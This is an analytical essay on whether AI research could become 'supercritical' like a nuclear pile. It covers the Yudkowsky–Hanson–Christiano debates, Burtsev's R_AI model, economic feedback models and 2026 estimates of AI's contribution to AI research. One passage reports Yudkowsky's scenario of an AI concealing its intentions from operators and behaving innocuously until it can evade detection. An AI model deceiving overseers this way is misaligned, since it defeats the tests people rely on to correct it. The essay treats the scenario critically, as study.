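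Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, while Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events. The reader admitted that Yudkowsky had no model that could put numbers on his forecast either. Hanson thought economists' theories of growth were "at least as well thought out and disciplined in contact with reality" as Yudkowsky's, and the reader conceded this. Hanson did not claim that the economists' theories were as precise as nuclear physics.

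Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson was in Fermi's position. Yudkowsky in 2008 was closer to Szilard in 1933, who could state the condition for a chain reaction but didn't know whether any element met it. Hanson was extrapolating from past changes in economic growth, including very sharp accelerations such as the one that came with farming, so he was not assuming that things would go on as before. But this method gives a forecaster little way of foreseeing an acceleration with a new kind of cause.

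### Whether AI has anything like k

A pile has two quantities that matter, the amount of fissile material and the number of neutrons. The material determines k, and the neutrons multiply without adding any material. A reader of the 2021 exchange objected that the simplest models of self-improving AI have only one quantity, intelligence, which produces more of itself. The reader suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire needs enough heat to keep burning and burning produces heat.

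The number of quantities affects whether there is a threshold at all. In a pile with no outside source, the number of neutrons n changes at the rate

dn/dt = (k − 1)n/T,

where T is the average time between generations. The sign changes at k = 1, which is the pile's threshold. Now let a be the ability of AI, h the rate at which people improve it, and r the strength of AI's own contribution:

da/dt = h + ra.

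If a starts at zero, the speed of progress at time t is heʳᵗ. For any r above zero, that speed grows by the same percentage every year from the first day, so there is no threshold to cross. When AI contributes as much as people do (ra = h), progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. This is closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

Astral Codex Ten raises a related problem, which is that a pile loses neutrons while an AI keeps each improvement it makes. In that sense, any AI that can consistently improve itself is already critical. The important question is whether the second breakthrough takes longer than the first because the easy ones are gone, or less time because the AI is now smarter.

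That question suggests how a threshold could return. The process speeds up if AI's ability to make progress grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. It peters out if the difficulty grows faster, even though no improvement is lost. Burtsev's counterpart of k compares these two rates of growth. So the objection shows that the pile is a poor model of how AI would improve itself, but AI could still have a threshold.

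AI could grow more explosively than a uranium chain reaction. In I. J. Good's feedback loop, a machine uses its ideas to build a better machine, as if neutrons could turn into more uranium. In such a pile, k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, would rise as the pile ran, and the reaction would grow faster than exponentially until something else limited it.

Yudkowsky himself raised a different difficulty with the comparison in 2008. A pile repeats the same event, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore expected an AI's growth to be less smooth and harder to calculate than a pile's. If improvements did trigger further improvements very regularly, he thought, one could still ignore the details and ask what the average multiplication factor was.

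But estimating an average of this kind accurately takes many events. At half a watt, Chicago Pile-1 had about 16 billion fissions a second, so chance hardly affected the result. Suppose researchers trace a hundred improvements to AI and count how many further improvements each one led to. If the true average is one and the counts vary randomly, as counts of independent events do, their estimate will typically be off by about 0.1. They couldn't tell a loop that averages 0.95 from one that averages 1.05, even if they agreed on what to count as one improvement.

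### Looking for an energy gap in AI

Another 2008 commenter used the nuclear pile to separate two questions that the debate had mixed together. The first was how fast AI would improve itself, and whether someone who had slightly misjudged it would still have time to stop it, as an operator stops a pile by pushing the control rods back in. The second was how powerful AI could eventually become, which the commenter compared to the difference between chemical and nuclear energy. The questions are separate, so a large multiplication factor would not by itself make AI enormously powerful.

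In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano writes that the gap between chemical and nuclear energy made such a difference because the amount of energy a weapon can carry matters a great deal in war. He notes that nuclear power doesn't seem to have been a major discontinuity, which is a strong point against using the pile as a precedent for a sudden economic leap. Power stations use the same fission reaction as bombs, but they compete on the price of electricity, where the energy gap matters much less.

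Grace found no obvious counterpart of this gap in AI. Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that abrupt advances don't need one. His examples included the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in how well computers played the board game Go. Christiano thought AlphaGo's jump was to be expected when a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He expected such jumps to be rare if companies came to invest trillions in AI, because somebody would already have made the easy gains.

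The bomb is an exception to the rule that heavy investment makes progress gradual, because even enormous spending didn't produce weak nuclear weapons first. The rule holds only where intermediate versions are possible and worth having. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about whether AI has useful intermediate versions at every level of capability.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that AI might not improve gradually is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech", but they have far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection had time to make only a limited number of genetic changes between the two, so a fairly small change in design must have produced a huge range of new abilities. If the same is true of AI, developers may improve weak systems for years and then add one piece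 that makes them general.

Christiano answered that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and reproduced in their environment, which has little to do with science or technology, so large, easy gains in those abilities could go unused for millions of years. AI developers, by contrast, look for usefulness directly and would take such gains as soon as they found them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to hire a sales team. Sales leap when it finally hires one, but few companies would leave such an easy gain untouched for years.

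Yudkowsky accepted that engineers and evolution look for different things. He still thought human evolution revealed something about minds in general, namely that a few changes can produce a kind of thinking that works across a huge range of problems. He said Christiano was assuming that developers would first find something less general but still good enough to transform the economy, and had not said concretely what it would be.

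Astral Codex Ten agreed with Christiano that the example of human evolution deserves little weight, and attempts to turn it into a timetable support this view. The blog notes that about 7 million years of evolution separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of 500 million since complex animals appeared. Scaled down to the 67 years or so that AI research had then lasted, that is about a year. Yudkowsky instead uses the last 10,000 years, in which humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI. He compares that to a month of AI progress, or possibly an hour. On the blog's scale, it would be about half a day. We can't use the example to predict how suddenly AI will improve if the answer depends this much on how we convert the dates.

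The chimpanzee example is also much weaker evidence than the energy gap was. Physicists could calculate the energy of fission before they built anything, but nobody has a comparable figure for how far human intelligence exceeds a chimpanzee's. People with brains much like ours lived for a few hundred thousand years before any of them farmed, so most of our power comes from knowledge that people built up and passed on. An AI might skip that delay, since it can learn from what people have already written. The example gives some reason to think a large gap is possible, but it doesn't show how large, or that developers would find nothing useful in between.

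### Fermi's understanding

The safety argument appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The experiment looks reckless by today's standards. The physicists built the pile in the middle of a large city, with no containment building, and hired high-school dropouts to stack the bricks. Compton didn't ask the university's president for permission because the president would have had to refuse. The supplement attributes the safe outcome to Fermi's understanding of the physics, and adds that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well.

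It then describes the same pile in a world where nobody understands why the bricks get warm. One character, Simplicio, sees no reason to stop stacking them, since scientists can't even agree on where the dangerous threshold is. Salviati replies that the disagreement should worry him more. He argues that if leading scientists think a lethal explosion is a serious possibility and can't calculate when it would start, they don't know enough to continue.

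Salviati is right about that, and his argument for caution works even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, but it does need some reason to think that a threshold exists. He says that mathematical models of self-reinforcing processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. But many such models can also die out, as Yudkowsky's own fizzle scenario does. Not knowing which kind of process AI research is may be a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence that AI will explode. The supplement goes further, saying that at some unknown point "we will run at breakneck speed" into disaster.

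Someone could also draw a more hopeful lesson from the same history. Fermi's group learned the critical size from piles too weak to do harm, so perhaps AI developers can learn what they need from weaker AI systems.

Yudkowsky doubts this because AI may react to the people studying it. As he wrote in 2013, uranium bricks don't try to push a cadmium rod back out, or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons. In the exchange with Christiano, he considers an AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. Expecting to be caught, it would do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. Tests of the weaker system would then give false reassurance. A nearly critical pile, by contrast, gives the same neutron count whether or not anyone is measuring it. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that the AI has goals it wants to hide, which is a separate claim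 that needs its own evidence.

Fermi's understanding was also less complete than the moral suggests. Nobody at Chicago knew about xenon-135, which lowers k at higher power, and the experiment could have ended badly if an unknown effect had raised k instead. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in the supplement, noting that the Castle Bravo bomb had three times its expected yield and that a similar surprise in 1942 could have left a "Chicago Exclusion Zone". They think the gamble may have been worth taking in wartime, partly because it risked a city rather than the whole human species.

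### The same debate in the 1890s

When the example is the atomic bomb, readers easily side with whoever predicts a leap, because they already know the bomb worked. One online dialogue is set in the late nineteenth century to avoid this advantage. In it, a Gradualist and a Catastrophist discuss the danger of future "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". The Sun stands for human intelligence, since it shows that something far more powerful than any known explosive is possible in nature, though nobody yet understands how. In a reply to readers, the dialogue's author explained that they were supposed to judge the arguments by what each side knew at the time.

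The Gradualist had good evidence. Every explosive anyone had made was chemical, and the strongest were less than twice as powerful as TNT. A forecast that this pattern would continue would have been correct for about fifty years. One reader objected that someone reasoning like the Catastrophist could equally have predicted jetpacks for everyone or routine travel to Mars.

The Catastrophist could have made a better case with some arithmetic. Each kilogram of the Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts, and many geologists thought that the Earth was hundreds of millions of years old. If the Sun had shone at its present rate for 300 million years, each kilogram would have released about 1.8 million megajoules, some 400,000 times as much as a kilogram of TNT and far more than any chemical fuel could supply. But physicists had a respectable alternative explanation, that the Sun stayed hot by slowly shrinking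 under its own gravity. This could account for only a few tens of millions of years of sunlight, and Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, concluded that the geologists had overestimated the Earth's age. In 1895, a person could reasonably have suspected that the Sun had an unknown source of energy, but could not have been sure.

Another reader pointed out that the Sun releases its energy very slowly for its size. Kilogram for kilogram, it gives off thousands of times less heat than a human body. The Sun showed that matter might hold an enormous store of energy, but not that anyone could release it all at once. Even someone who was sure the store existed would have had no good reason to expect a bomb. Similarly, human intelligence shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that machines will reach or pass it in one leap.

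The Catastrophist could therefore have defended the claim that such explosives were possible and worth watching for, but not that they were likely. The Gradualist could have defended a forecast that chemistry would limit explosives for the next few decades, but not forever. Rutherford and Soddy's 1903 estimate for radioactive substances settled whether atoms stored enough energy. The first good evidence that people could release that energy quickly came when physicists counted the neutrons from fission in 1939, six years before the bomb.

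## A multiplication factor for AI research

Physicists compared the neutrons a pile gained with the neutrons it lost to find out whether it would sustain a chain reaction. Burtsev makes a similar comparison for AI research. Better AI makes research more productive, but each advance uses up an easier improvement and leaves harder ones. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI to research by the rate at which progress gets harder, and calls the result the recursive reproduction number, R_AI.

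### Deriving R_AI

Burtsev measures AI's research capability, x, by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks at fixed prices. For each task, he takes the logarithm of the factor by which its cost has fallen since the start, and x is the weighted average of these logarithms. If every task becomes half as expensive, x rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. Because x is logarithmic, a steady rise in x means that costs fall by the same percentage every year.

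Five quantities determine how fast x rises:

- Baseline productivity, r, covers everything that drives research without AI's help, such as staff, money and computing power.
- Recursive gain, a, is how much a rise in x would increase the productivity of later research if laboratories could use all of it.
- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain, between zero and one, that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. It isn't the same as autonomy. A laboratory where people quickly check and adopt good AI work can have a high χ, while a fully automated one whose output keeps failing tests has a low χ.
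- Frontier hardening, σ, is how quickly research gets less productive as x rises.
- Feedback delay, τ, is the time between an improvement in AI and its return as higher research productivity.

The speed of progress is then

dx/dt = r × f[x(t)] × exp(Φ[x(t − τ)]).

Here f(x) is the productivity of research at capability x without help from AI, and σ is the proportional rate at which f falls as x rises. The exponential is the multiplier from AI's help, and the slope of Φ is χa. The multiplier depends on the value of x a time τ earlier, because researchers today work with AI that earlier research produced.

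To find the threshold, Burtsev works out what happens to a small lead. Imagine that a laboratory picks up a useful trick from outside, which puts it ahead of its expected path by a small amount ξ. If it was progressing at speed v, the lead changes at approximately the rate

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ).

The term with σ is negative because the laboratory is now working on harder problems. The term with χa is positive because, after the delay, it has better AI to help. A lead stays the same size when the two cancel, which requires χa = σ. So the threshold is at one for the ratio

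R_AI = χa/σ.

For example, suppose a step in capability could make later research 5 percent more productive, but only 80 percent of this gain gets through the development process, leaving 4 percent. If the same step makes further progress 5 percent harder, R_AI is 0.8, and the lead shrinks. If the step could instead make research 7.5 percent more productive, 6 percent would get through, R_AI would be 1.2, and the lead would grow.

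AI can keep improving when r is below one. With no delay and a constant r, the trick only moves the laboratory to a later point on the same path, so the laboratory stays the same number of months ahead. Its lead in capability grows if progress is speeding up and shrinks if progress is slowing down. The threshold therefore separates research that speeds up by itself from research that gradually slows down.

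### How well the nuclear quantities match

| In a pile | In AI research | How good is the match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication factor, k | R_AI | Good as a boundary. But at k = 1 the neutron level is steady, while at R_AI = 1 research costs keep falling exponentially |
| Number of neutrons | Lead in capability, ξ | Poor. Extra neutrons hardly change k at low power, but extra capability changes R_AI |
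| Neutrons released per fission | Recursive gain, a | Fair. Physicists measured the first within months, but nobody has separately measured the second |
| Share of neutrons that cause another fission | Operational closure, χ | Good. Each is the part of a possible gain that isn't wasted |
| Loss of neutrons | Frontier hardening, σ | Poor. A lost neutron is gone, but AI keeps its improvements and only the next ones get harder |
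| Neutrons from a separate source | Baseline productivity, r | Fair. Each adds to the total without changing the multiplication factor |
| Time between generations | Feedback delay, τ | Good in the mathematics, but τ is billions of times longer |
| Xenon, which lowers k at high power | Human review and experiments that can't keep up, which lower χ | Fair |
| Size and materials of the pile | No separate counterpart | Poor. Builders set k, but nobody sets R_AI directly |
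| Energy per fission | None | R_AI doesn't measure what an advance is worth outside research |

The most important mismatch is in how much control people have over the multiplication factor. Fermi set k by laying bricks and moving cadmium, and it stayed almost constant while the neutrons multiplied. In Burtsev's model, capability grows and also helps determine χ and σ, and therefore R_AI. AI research could cross the threshold through its own progress, or drop back below it, without anyone making a decision comparable to adding a layer to the pile.

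Cutting a laboratory's budget also differs from pushing in a control rod, because a smaller r slows progress without changing R_AI at a given level of capability. To lower R_AI, the laboratory would have to change the loop itself, for example by using less of the research that AI produces.

### The same threshold in economics

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same threshold as Burtsev from the economics of innovation, so the result doesn't depend on how he sets up the problem. They use algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train AI of a given ability. They describe each link in the feedback by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent.

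Let e₁ be the direct effect of A on the rate of further improvement, e₂ the effect of A on AI's capabilities, and e₃ the effect of those capabilities on the rate of further improvement. With the number of people and the amount of computing power fixed, the growth rate of A rises as A rises if

e₁ + e₂e₃ > 1.

When e₁ is below one, this is the same as

e₂e₃/(1 − e₁) > 1.

The numerator is the strength of AI's feedback on research, and the denominator is how quickly progress gets harder. If x is the logarithm of A, these are exactly Burtsev's χa and σ. With e₁ = 0.5 and e₂e₃ = 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and the fraction is 0.8. If e₂e₃ rises to 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and the fraction is 1.2. The sum and the fraction always fall on the same side of 1, but they differ, so an estimate of either shouldn't be read as an estimate of the other.

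In this model, even fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because improvements could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional way to judge whether fully automated research would take off is to look at past growth rates. For example, if laboratories have doubled their research inputs every year while the quality of their algorithms has tripled, each 1 percent of extra input has produced more than 1 percent of extra quality, even though ideas were getting harder to find. If better algorithms let the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers, algorithmic progress should accelerate. This method estimates the return on human research and assumes that AI research will have the same return.

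*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from the rest of the economy. In its model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

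This changes which processes count as part of the chain reaction. Burtsev treats money and computing power mainly as part of r, outside the loop, so buying more chips doesn't change R_AI. Davidson and colleagues count a chip purchase as feedback if AI earns the money for it. A research system that is subcritical with fixed computing power can therefore be supercritical once the calculation includes the computers its own earnings will buy. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, an AI research loop with a strength of 0.7 would reach the threshold if the economic loops added 0.3.

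Both calculations are valid, but they address different questions. The narrower one is about whether better software could set off an acceleration on existing computers. The broader one includes construction and investment, which usually take longer.

### Why the crossing could be hard to see

In the equation for a small lead, v multiplies both the slowdown from harder problems and the speed-up from better AI. Doubling r doubles v, so progress becomes twice as fast, but R_AI stays the same. A well-funded laboratory could progress very quickly with R_AI at 0.5, while a poor one progressed slowly with R_AI at 1.5.Crossing the threshold needn't produce a visible bend in a chart of AI's capabilities either. Just above it, a small lead grows at a rate of about

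vσ(R_AI − 1)/(1 + vσR_AIτ),

which rises smoothly from zero as R_AI passes one. At the starting speed of Burtsev's baseline without feedback, v is 1/24 per year and σ is 2. With τ at half a year and R_AI at 1.1, a lead would take about 87 years to double. Nobody could tell this apart from ordinary progress, and the conditions would change long before the 87 years were up.

The pile also changed slowly near its threshold, but Fermi had to wait hours rather than decades, and he had already predicted the threshold from measurements made before the pile reached it.

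A similar forecast is possible for AI in principle, because a small lead fades more slowly as R_AI approaches one. But at the same starting speed, a lead would take about 86 years to halve when R_AI is 0.9, so estimating a, χ and σ directly would be a better way to find out how close AI research is to the threshold.

### What the feedback delay limits

If research runs very fast compared with the delay, a laboratory soon exhausts what it can do with its present AI and has to wait for the next system. Each round then multiplies a small lead by R_AI, just as each generation of neutrons multiplies their number by k. However much money or effort the laboratory adds, the lead can't grow faster than

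ln(R_AI)/τ.

Burtsev uses a delay of half a year in his main examples. The table shows the doubling time at this upper limit and at the starting speed of his baseline. The last row is for prompt neutrons in a graphite-like pile, even though the materials of 1942 could not reach values of k this high.

| Process | Doubling time at a factor of 1.1 | At a factor of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead in AI research, upper limit | 3.6 years | 0.5 years |
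| Lead in AI research, at the baseline's starting speed | about 87 years | about 9 years |
| Neutrons, with about a thousandth of a second per generation | 0.007 seconds | 0.001 seconds |

A factor of 1.1 would make a pile impossible to control by hand, but with the same factor in AI research, people would have years to notice. At R_AI = 2, research would have to run about twenty times as fast as the baseline for a lead to double once a year. Burtsev adds that other limits, such as how much research people and machines can usefully do in parallel, may apply before the delay does.

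But x is a logarithm, whereas neutrons are simply counted, so the AI figures look less dramatic than they are. Doubling a lead in x squares the ratio of costs. If one laboratory's research costs were 1.1 times another's, and R_AI stayed at 2 at the upper limit, the ratio would be 4.6 after two years and 21 after two and a half.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats the same delay more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls it the generation time, after the quantity of that name in nuclear chain reactions, epidemics and population growth. Many models of self-improving AI have no such delay, and in some of them capability rises to infinity by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord proves that this can't happen if every trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of trips fit in before any given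 date and each one adds a finite amount of capability.

If a system starts with capability 1 and continuously improves at a rate equal to the square of its capability per half-year, its capability reaches infinity after half a year. If each gain instead arrives after a half-year delay, capability is 2 after the first half-year, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. A fixed delay rules out the singularity but still allows growth much faster than exponential.

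A singularity requires the delay itself to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI repeatedly doubles the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years and each one halves the time needed for the next, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real feedback loops could become arbitrarily short, because training a model or making a chip always takes some time.

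In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Ord says of such models in general that an infinite value is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, so the simulated date needs careful reading. The simulation could still be a good guide to the years of rapid acceleration beforehand.

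AI research also has several loops with different delays. Ord's examples include AI that modifies the software around a model, which might take very little time, and AI that develops new tools for making chips, which could take years. Burtsev's model has a single delay, but extending it to two gives a counterpart of prompt criticality:

| Strength of a one-week loop | Strength of a one-year loop | Total | Shortest doubling time of a lead |
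| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | about 14 months |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 1.1 | about 3 months |

The total is 1.1 in both rows. In the upper row, the one-week loop can't sustain itself without the slow one, much as Chicago Pile-1 couldn't run on prompt neutrons alone. In the lower row it can, and growth is more than four times as fast. Measuring R_AI alone would not reveal this difference.

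### How a supercritical period can end

A pile stays supercritical until someone inserts a control rod, or until its own heat or waste products lower k. AI research can become subcritical again if its successes use up the improvements that AI is good at finding.

Cunningham and colleagues show how this could happen when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient lowers the total to 55 units. Making it a hundred times as efficient lowers the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring the total below 50. At the start, a 1 percent improvement in that process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5 percent, but after the hundredfold improvement, the same step adds only about 0.01 percent. The feedback weakens by the same proportion,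 so the growth spurt stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

Burtsev represents the exhaustion of easy improvements with a frontier, which he sets at x = 1. Research gets harder without limit as x approaches it:

σ = β/(1 − x),

where β is 2 in his main scenarios. He also assumes that χ rises from 0.5 towards one as AI gets better. These two changes push R_AI in opposite directions. With a recursive gain of 3, it starts at 0.75, passes one at about x = 0.11, peaks at about 1.06, and falls below one again at about x = 0.30.

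The frontier is the limit of one way of doing research, not of intelligence in general. A new architecture or theoretical advance could move it outwards and start another supercritical period. If so, AI might progress in several bursts, with ordinary research between them to find the next advance.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev ran the model with four values of a, keeping everything else the same. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many important tasks, at x = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs much better, at x = 0.8. The values of R_AI below follow from his formula, and the times are in years from 2026.

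| Scenario | a | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

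In the smooth scaling scenario, feedback brings ASI forward by about 22 years, even though R_AI stays far below the threshold of one. In the weakly supercritical scenario, R_AI rises slightly above one for a short time, and AI ends up far ahead of the baseline. Much of that lead comes from feedback while R_AI is below one.

The shortest interval depends on a very strong assumption. In both of the fastest scenarios, AI research is already supercritical in 2026, and in the rapid transition R_AI starts at 3.75. So the scenario isn't evidence that research will cross the threshold, or that an R_AI slightly above one would have such dramatic effects.

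The interval of 0.45 years is also shorter than the half-year feedback delay, so AI reaches the upper threshold before any system at the lower one has begun to help with research. The last stage of the leap therefore comes entirely from the earlier contributions of less capable AI. If the scenario were accurate, people who waited for AGI before deciding how to respond would find the work leading to ASI already well advanced.

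Burtsev says the scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. He has no direct measurements of a, β or how quickly χ rises, and he chose the positions of AGI and ASI himself. The 72-year interval without feedback also depends on these choices. If β were 1 instead of 2, and the baseline still reached AGI in 24 years, the interval would be about 32 years.

Burtsev chose the no-feedback baseline of 24 years to fit surveys in which experts gave dates of around 2050 for something like AGI. Many of those experts probably expected AI to help with research, so adding feedback to the baseline may count the same effect twice.

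It is also uncertain whether one scale can cover both research ability and AGI. Burtsev's x measures the cost of research tasks, and he doesn't present it as a general measure of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient, where progress is relatively easy to check, while improving much more slowly at work where good results are hard to recognise or data are scarce. The loop would then be supercritical without producing the leap to ASI in the scenarios.

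Hardware limits could also keep researchers from running a system they know how to build. In one set of examples, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs a hundred times as much computing power as AGI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year. If capacity is twice what AGI needs when AGI arrives, it takes nearly 16 years to reach what ASI needs. That is longer than the interval of about 12 years in the weakly supercritical scenario, even though R_AI is the same at each level of capability.

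### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

Two pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction may do so when they are close together, because neutrons that escape from one can split nuclei in the other. Improvements in AI can pass between laboratories in a similar way, through publications, shared software, new hires and access to one another's models.

Suppose that each unit of extra capability at one laboratory leads to another 0.8 units there and 0.3 units at a rival, and vice versa. Each laboratory would be subcritical on its own, with a factor of 0.8, but the pair would be supercritical, because each unit leads to 1.1 units in total. For larger and less symmetrical groups, Burtsev puts these effects into a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, which gives the long-run multiplication per round.

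This makes R_AI harder to measure than k was for a single pile. A company could correctly measure a value well below one for its own research, but that value could be too low for the industry as a whole. To estimate the combined factor, someone would have to trace how much each laboratory's advances help the others, and the laboratories might not want to share that information.

Burtsev compares three imaginary arrangements:

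| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

In Burtsev's comparison, competing blocs reach AGI first, but the open ecosystem gets from AGI to ASI fastest, despite putting in the least effort. Each of its members is subcritical alone, and the exchange between them sustains the acceleration. The comparison shows that sharing could matter more than spending, but not that it would, because Burtsev gives each arrangement its own effort, delay and feedback strength, and estimates none of these from real laboratories.

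## What measurements of AI's feedback on AI research show

Physicists had measured k for the materials of Chicago Pile-1 before the pile went critical, but nobody has made an equivalent measurement for AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate possible by dividing the feedback into three quantities that are easier to look up or guess:

- The return to research is how many percent more efficient algorithms eventually become for each 1 percent of extra research effort.
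- The effect of capability on research is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop, which, like R_AI, has a threshold at one.

### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, developers each year needed only a third as much computing power as the year before to reach the same ability. Laboratories' staff and chips were also roughly tripling each year. The two growth rates were therefore about equal, which makes the return about 1.

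The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Training a model with e times (about 2.7 times) as much computing power adds about 6.5 points, and the analysis assumes that algorithms e times as efficient would add the same. The feedback loop then reaches its threshold if each extra point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

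To see how much a point has actually been worth, they compare two models from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and one influential trial found that it slowed programmers down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent a point, and the strength of the loop is

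1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though it appears to be strengthening. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them call the calculation "very loose". They are least sure how much a more capable AI speeds up algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

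The table shows what happens to the result when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- |
| Original figures | 0.56 |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human work, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, not three | 0.47 |
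| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year | 1.18 |

All of these assumptions are plausible. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. But the tenfold figure, which puts the loop above the threshold, comes from a 2026 estimate of algorithmic progress. Plausible estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, whereas physicists in 1940 already had good reason to think that uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction.

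The calculation also averages the productivity gain over 16 points, while the threshold depends on the gain from the latest points. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four would have added about 19 percent. And the calculation combines a survey about one model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the index score of another.

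A different method gives a lower estimate. If a laboratory divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly matches that input's contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI. If a laboratory spent a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the loop's strength would be between 0.10 and 0.20.

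The tenth is only an example, because no laboratory has published the real share, which may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 percent or less when that period began.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which also implies a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. The loop is subcritical by both his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues, but by theirs it would need to become only 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself.

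### What the laboratories' own figures measure

Laboratories mostly publish figures on how much work AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

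*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so both steps depend on the judgement of the system whose work is being measured. The index could also rise if cheap AI labour led staff to start many small tasks they would previously have skipped.

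Ghaffary calls the result "the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up development of future models" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The result is good evidence that people are handing more work to AI, but it doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If all tasks took equally long and had to be done one after another, doing 26 percent of them instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast.

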